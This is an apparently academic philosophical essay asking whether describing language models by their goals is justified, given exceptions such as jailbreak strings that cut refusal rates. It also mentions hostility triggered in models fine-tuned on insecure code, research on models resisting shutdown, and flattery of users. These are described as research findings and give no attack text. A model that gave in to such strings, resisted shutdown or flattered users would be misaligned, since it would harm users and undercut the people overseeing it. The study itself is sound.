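If we describe the 1,000 ordinary choices and the 1,000 adversarial ones together, the rule is wrong 550 times out of 2,000. The description takes about 1,800 bits, slightly fewer than listing every choice. Using the rule only for ordinary inputs and listing the other 1,000 choices one by one takes about 1,390 bits, plus the bits needed to specify which inputs are ordinary. If a short clause such as "inputs with no meaningless string" can specify them, the total stays well below 1,800 bits. If we can separate the two groups only by listing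 their members, that list alone takes almost 2,000 bits, so separating them saves nothing.

So the defender needs a short way to specify the inputs on which the goal-level description works, without referring to whether it works. This looks feasible for some attacks, since a long string of gibberish is easy to recognise. It is harder for the cues that brought out hostility in models fine-tuned on insecure code, such as a request to answer in a Python string, because they look harmless and nobody would have listed them in advance.

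A pattern can also disappear for one kind of behaviour and survive for another. Meaningless strings sometimes weakened a model's refusal signal but left its harm signal high. On those inputs, the Assistant's aversion to harm may not help predict whether it will refuse, but may still help predict how it would answer if asked whether the request was dangerous.

Dennett accepts this sort of limit in a simpler system. In the Game of Life, predicting a glider's path takes much less work than updating every cell, but stray debris can destroy the glider. Predictions about gliders therefore need the word "usually" or a condition that nothing gets in the way. The same is true of a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, which would need about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its moves by asking which are good, until debris drifted in and broke it. The rules of chess don't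 cover debris, much as the Assistant's goals don't cover a meaningless string.

### Laws with exceptions

The same thing happens throughout science. In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor explained why the laws of economics and psychology have exceptions even if those of physics do not. His example was Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. People have paid with shell beads, banknotes and signatures on cheques, which are very unlikely to have anything in common that would interest a physicist. Each form of payment has its own physical consequences, which usually match what the economic law predicts. Occasionally they do not, and the economic law has an exception even though no physical law has been broken. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no general law.

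The parallel with a language model is fairly close. Many different activations may count as the Assistant objecting to a request, and most of them lead to a refusal. A string of text can produce a state that still counts as objecting but leads to compliance. If such a state showed that goals are mere summaries, the same argument would show that money is a mere summary too, along with nearly everything else people study outside physics.

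A determined sceptic may not mind that. Kim (2012), in *Against Laws in the Special Sciences*, argues that no science other than fundamental physics has laws, and that this does not lessen their standing as sciences. Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that a generalisation can explain things if it would still hold under a relevant range of changes, which is a matter of degree and allows exceptions. On his view, how much one can change the request before "the Assistant refuses harmful requests" fails matters more than whether that generalisation is a law.

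The comparison with economics doesn't settle which kind of exception we are dealing with. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), distinguished two kinds of rough generalisation. We can sharpen a homonomic one by adding conditions in the vocabulary it already uses. The exceptions to a heteronomic one suggest that a precise law is at work, but we can state that law only in a different vocabulary. Davidson thought that most practical knowledge is heteronomic, and that generalisations about the mind have to be, because too many non-mental things affect the mind.

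Some failed goal-level predictions had homonomic repairs, which stay within the vocabulary of beliefs and goals. Google DeepMind repaired its forecast about shutdown by saying what the model believed about its instructions, and the repaired forecast worked in new cases. The repair for meaningless strings is heteronomic, since it has to mention activations or tokens. The need for such a repair gives the sceptic a better argument than the mere existence of exceptions. But Davidson still held that beliefs are real and have physical effects, because each particular belief or decision is also a physical event, even though no strict law describes it in those terms.

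### Describing an irrational agent

The philosopher Stephen Stich raised a different objection to Dennett. The intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do, so it seems unable to describe someone who is being irrational. But people are often irrational, and we seem to describe their mistakes well in terms of what they believe.

In reply, Dennett discussed a boy selling lemonade who gives a customer too little change. We expect the boy to be surprised when the customer points this out, then to apologise and hand over the rest. We predict this by treating him as a sensible person who wants to be honest and thinks he has been. But we may be unable to say exactly which false belief led to the mistake, and there need not be a precise one. He may have misread a coin, got the subtraction wrong or just not paid attention. To explain the mistake, we have to switch to the design stance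 and ask how he does sums.

Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved rather like this boy when it denied that 3 + 5 = 8, then apologised and agreed. Its goal of being accurate explains the apology and the correction but not the "No", and it probably held no belief about the sum that would explain that answer. Dennett's reply works well here because the mistake is small and the rest of the behaviour makes sense.

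Explaining an agent's behavior by a mistaken belief works less well when its mistakes are widespread. Davidson argued that we can attribute a mistaken belief to someone only against a background of beliefs that are mostly true and consistent. If too many of a person's beliefs are confused, we can no longer say what any of them are about. The GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code, which gave five incompatible accounts of who it was, comes much closer to this limit than Haiku does.

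Stich later argued that we describe other people's beliefs by comparing them with our own, which lets us make sense of mistakes we might make ourselves. Language models make some errors that no person would make, so if Stich was right, we have nothing to compare those errors with.

### Autonomy in degrees

The defence so far has been that a goal can belong to a real pattern. Autonomy is a stronger claim, and Fodor's critics have doubted that he was entitled to it. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, complains that Fodor wavers between two meanings of "autonomy", one about knowledge and the other about what the world is like. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, sets out the complaint in detail.

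If the autonomy of higher-level sciences only means that ecologists can work without consulting quantum physicists, it may just reflect that the physics is too hard for them. The stronger claim that higher-level facts are independent of physics is hard to believe. Loewer illustrates it by imagining that God chooses every physical fact and is then still free to decide whether oranges are square. Fodor himself held that the physical facts settle all the others, so he can't accept this picture. Likewise, a language model's mechanism settles the facts about the Assistant.

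Todorović and Bregant (2025) make a related criticism in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*. They argue that strict autonomy conflicts with the success of cognitive science, which combines methods and explanations from several levels. Research on AI agents does the same. For example, some of the most informative experiments on jailbreaks compared a model's behavior with its activations.

Robertson thinks Fodor and his critics have overlooked an intermediate position, in which some lower-level details matter and others don't. A region can govern its own schools and still depend on the national government for money. Robertson's main example is a kettle. The motion of the water molecules obviously affects whether the water boils. But once we know that the temperature is 100°C, under normal conditions, it makes no difference which molecule is moving in which direction. If $A$ is the boiling, $B$ is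 the temperature and $b$ is the exact motion of the molecules, then

$$P(A \mid b) > P(A), \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(A \mid B, b) \approx P(A \mid B).$$

The first part is that the detail matters when it is all we have. The second is that it stops mattering, or nearly does, once we know the higher-level fact. Robertson calls this screening off. A fact about one level is autonomous from a detail only given some other fact at the higher level.

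The approximation sign allows for exceptions. Robertson discusses "deviant microstates", detailed arrangements that count as $B$ but don't lead to $A$, such as a Game of Life grid with debris heading for the glider. We can often restore exact screening off by stating background conditions that exclude them, just as cooks at sea level can ignore the fact that water boils at a lower temperature on Everest. Truly random exceptions don't undermine screening off. If chance alone determines which smokers with exactly the same risk factors develop cancer, no further detail would improve the forecast.

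This is a good way to think about goals. Suppose a model refuses 97% to 99% of harmful requests across ordinary differences in phrasing, but only 20% of those that contain a certain string. Given that a request is harmful, its ordinary phrasing hardly affects whether the Assistant refuses, but the string matters a great deal. The refusal is therefore autonomous from ordinary phrasing but not from the string, and we need not give a single verdict on the whole level of description. Robertson likewise applies the idea to particular facts rather than entire theories. Evolutionary biology can explain, without quantum mechanics, why robins migrate, but explaining how a robin finds its way apparently requires quantum mechanics.

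Sceptics may suspect that background conditions are another excuse to ignore awkward cases. Robertson admits that scientists can't always state these conditions, but is reassured that someone could in principle discover them. This is less reassuring for language models. Engineers know how altitude affects a kettle, but nobody can yet list the conditions that might similarly affect a model.

### Testing whether a level is closed

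Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, offer a stricter standard. They start from the idea that software follows its own rules whatever hardware it runs on. When a program sets $c = a + b$, the value of $c$ depends on the values of $a$ and $b$ and not on the state of individual electrons. They call a level informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full details would. If $X$ stands for the detailed states of the system and $Z$ for the higher-level states they add up to, we can write the condition as

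$$I\big(X_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}} \mid Z_{\text{past}}\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that the detailed past adds to a prediction of the higher level's future, for someone who already knows the higher level's past.

To make this testable, Rosas and colleagues compare two ideal predictors of the higher level. One uses detailed histories and groups together those that lead to the same forecast. The other does the same using only the higher-level history. The first usually predicts better. If it does not, the level is closed. The groups of three cells that turn rule 146 into rule 128 pass this test, because details from inside the groups never improve a prediction about them.

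Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure, which requires that setting the higher-level variables be enough to guarantee the higher-level result. In *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) uses closure in a similar way, to say when a level is well defined, though he describes scientific disciplines as only "semi-autonomous".

Closure complements Dennett's test. In the example with 1,000 choices, the observer used 282 bits to list the exceptions, and knowing the mechanism could eliminate at most those bits. If the 50 errors are truly random, it eliminates none of the bits, and the level is closed even though the forecast is wrong 5% of the time. If some feature of the activations marks every error, knowing the mechanism could eliminate all 282 bits. A level can be closed but useless, like the row for rule 110 that soon contains only 0s. Adding every detail of the mechanism to a level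 also closes it, but then the description is no shorter. An interesting level has to do reasonably well on both tests.

If we only want to forecast rates, the exceptions add much less to the length of the description. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* notes that Dennett considers patterns in a single stretch of data. It argues that if we instead want to describe what the data are typically like, randomness is easy to compress, since we can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. A rule plus "wrong 5% of the time" takes only about 110 bits and describes the agent's usual behaviour quite well, though it doesn't identify which choices will be the exceptions.

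### Which failures break closure

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for the same harmful information. It refuses 99% of the 900 requests in ordinary language, but 20% of the 100 that contain a meaningless string. Someone who knows only that the requests are harmful should expect a refusal about 91% of the time, which leaves 0.43 bits of uncertainty per request. Knowing which requests contain the string reduces that to 0.14 bits. The goal-level description therefore leaves out 0.29 bits of information about whether the model will refuse, so the level is not closed.

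The same numbers could arise for a different reason. In the 100 unusual cases, there might be no string, and the model might instead believe that it is helping a doctor treat a poisoned patient. An observer who knows only the model's goal would again be missing 0.29 bits. But beliefs are part of the goal-level description, so adding this one would recover the missing information without any mention of the mechanism. A missing belief therefore need not break closure. Closure would fail if the exact words that persuaded the model still helped to predict its answer after the belief was taken into account.

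This also shows that a forecast can fail even when closure holds. In the treatment example from Bellot and colleagues, the forecast may fail because the observer can't tell what the AI believes about the new setting. Knowing the AI's goal and beliefs would still be enough to determine its choice.

Attributing the wrong goal to an agent also leaves closure intact, since "it runs to the right-hand end" predicts the CoinRun agent well once someone has thought of it. When a model switches characters, each character may be predictable from its own goals, but the switch usually depends on details that are irrelevant to both characters' goals. The agent level is therefore roughly closed between switches but not at the moment of switching. Errors of ability often depend on tokens, so closure fails for the prediction "it will get the sum right" but may still hold for "it will try".

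Variation between runs is hard to classify because a model's random numbers come from a program with a definite starting value. If that value counts as a lower-level detail, it can help predict nearly every uncertain choice, so no agent that samples its words is closed. If it doesn't count, sampling is no more of a problem for closure than Robertson's random cancers. Leaving the starting value out seems reasonable, since it has nothing to do with the request or the model's character.

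The test is also too strict if researchers may look at the mechanism just before the agent acts. A model's activations immediately before a reply indicate whether it is about to refuse, so they almost always improve on a forecast from its goals. The same is true of people, whose nerves fire before their hands move. Dennett imagined two good but slightly different interpretations of one woman that predict different choices in a momentous decision. Evidence from just before she acts will favour one, but he didn't think this refutes the other, because both deliberately leave out such details to make prediction practical. A fair test of closure would therefore compare forecasts made at the same time, well before the action, and report how many bits the mechanistic detail adds, not just whether it adds any.

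Nobody seems to have measured how much internal detail would improve on goal-based predictions of a language-model agent's actions. The closest evidence comes from the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, where the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than a map reconstructed from its activations. In that case, this kind of internal detail added little that a simple goal-based prediction had missed.

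### What interpretationists should say

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if they explain its behaviour well, so failed predictions bear directly on whether it has them. Someone who thinks beliefs are particular structures inside the system might treat such failures as a side issue.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that to "explain well" is, roughly, to be simple enough compared with rival explanations and to predict accurately enough across a wide enough range of possible circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is no simpler than citing gravity, and it gets more cases wrong. Explaining a coffee purchase by the buyer's desire for coffee is far simpler than explaining it by the buyer's cells, and loses little accuracy.

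In Lederman and Mahowald's main example, GPT-4 had to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and then state true facts about them. It described the career of "Marion Starlight", who was evidently Robespierre. If we suppose that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre, we can predict how it will answer further questions about Starlight. They count this as some evidence that language models have intentions, for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence.

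Their definition gives interpretationists a sensible way to deal with failures. A failure makes the explanation less accurate or narrows the circumstances in which it works, and each repair makes it less simple. The explanation still qualifies unless these losses become too large. The definition uses "sufficiently" three times, and the third use, which applies to the range of circumstances, matters most here because an input with a meaningless string is certainly a possible circumstance. Interpretationists should say which circumstances count before they look at the results, because otherwise they can always declare the range wide enough.

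Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They think language models represent the world but find the evidence for beliefs and desires inconclusive. They see instability as the most serious threat, since a small change in the prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies for further study.

One reply is that each session with a model creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent that plays chess with you today has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote yesterday. This reply works quite well for coding agents, because an observer can usually read the goal in the user's instructions. Without such instructions, describing the agent's goal may take more information than listing its choices. A goal that takes 100 bits to state is longer than a full record of a session with only 20 yes-or-no choices,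 which takes 20 bits. The reply also doesn't explain contradictions inside a single answer, like Haiku's about 3 + 5.

The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. If so, its answers should change when the user seems to want something different. This may explain flattery, but it can't explain the failures that most need explaining. A user who adds a meaningless string still wants the same thing, and someone who asks about 9.8 and 9.11 wants the right answer in either format.

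Interpretationists would do better to accept that the behaviour is unstable in places and attribute only what the stable behaviour supports. They can say that a model intends "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre, that it has an aversion to harm which guides its answers to ordinary requests, and that under some strings there is no fact about whether it still wants to refuse. Dennett would allow this, since he thinks two interpretations can disagree about important cases without any deeper fact that settles which is right. But interpretationists should conclude that there is no such fact only after looking for evidence that favours one interpretation over the other, as researchers did for resistance to shutdown.

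Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for people who identify beliefs with internal representations, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Fodor, who identified beliefs this way, held that if beliefs are real, there must be a clean process in the brain that noise partly hides, like the program that printed perfect bars and then scattered dots over them. Dennett replied that bars can also appear without such a program. He made some from a blurred picture by repeatedly changing small groups of dots to their majority colour.

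Comparing a jailbroken model to a drugged author follows Fodor's picture, in which the character stays intact but its performance is faulty. The harm signal that survives some jailbreak strings gives this picture a little support. If researchers found that the Assistant's goals generally survive in the same way, the sceptic would have to explain why a mere summary has such a definite counterpart inside the model. If they found only many separate habits, interpretationists could still follow Dennett, but their case would depend entirely on how well agent descriptions predict behaviour.

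### The best case for each side

The sceptic's best case rests on how exceptions to goal-based predictions arise in language models, since every science above physics has exceptions. Reasons and disruptions both reach a model as tokens, so nobody can say in terms of goals when a goal-based prediction is safe to use. Its safety depends on the same inputs that attackers find to defeat it. To learn how far to trust the prediction, developers have to study the model's training and activations. The sceptic can conclude that the mechanism determines both what the model does and when it is worth mentioning goals. On this view, describing a model by its goals is like treating the Earth as a single point in a calculation, which is useful until the details matter, and only someone who knows the details can say when that will be.

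The defender can reply that the mechanism-level description is not the superior rival that step 4 requires. It covers one model and one input at a time, while one goal-level explanation of resistance to shutdown covered three models with different weights. No description in terms of weights has done that. Even the account of meaningless strings uses goal-level terms. Researchers call one signal "harm" and another "refusal" because of how they relate to requests and replies. In a description that mentioned only numbers and tokens, compliance with a harmful request wouldn't count as an exception, because there would be no rule for it to break.

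To make this case, the defender has to settle for partial autonomy, which covers only some behaviour over some range of inputs and which researchers have to measure. That range may be wide enough for almost any practical purpose when a coding agent is fixing an ordinary bug. But the sceptic has the stronger argument about refusals under attack until someone can state briefly, and in advance, which inputs to exclude.
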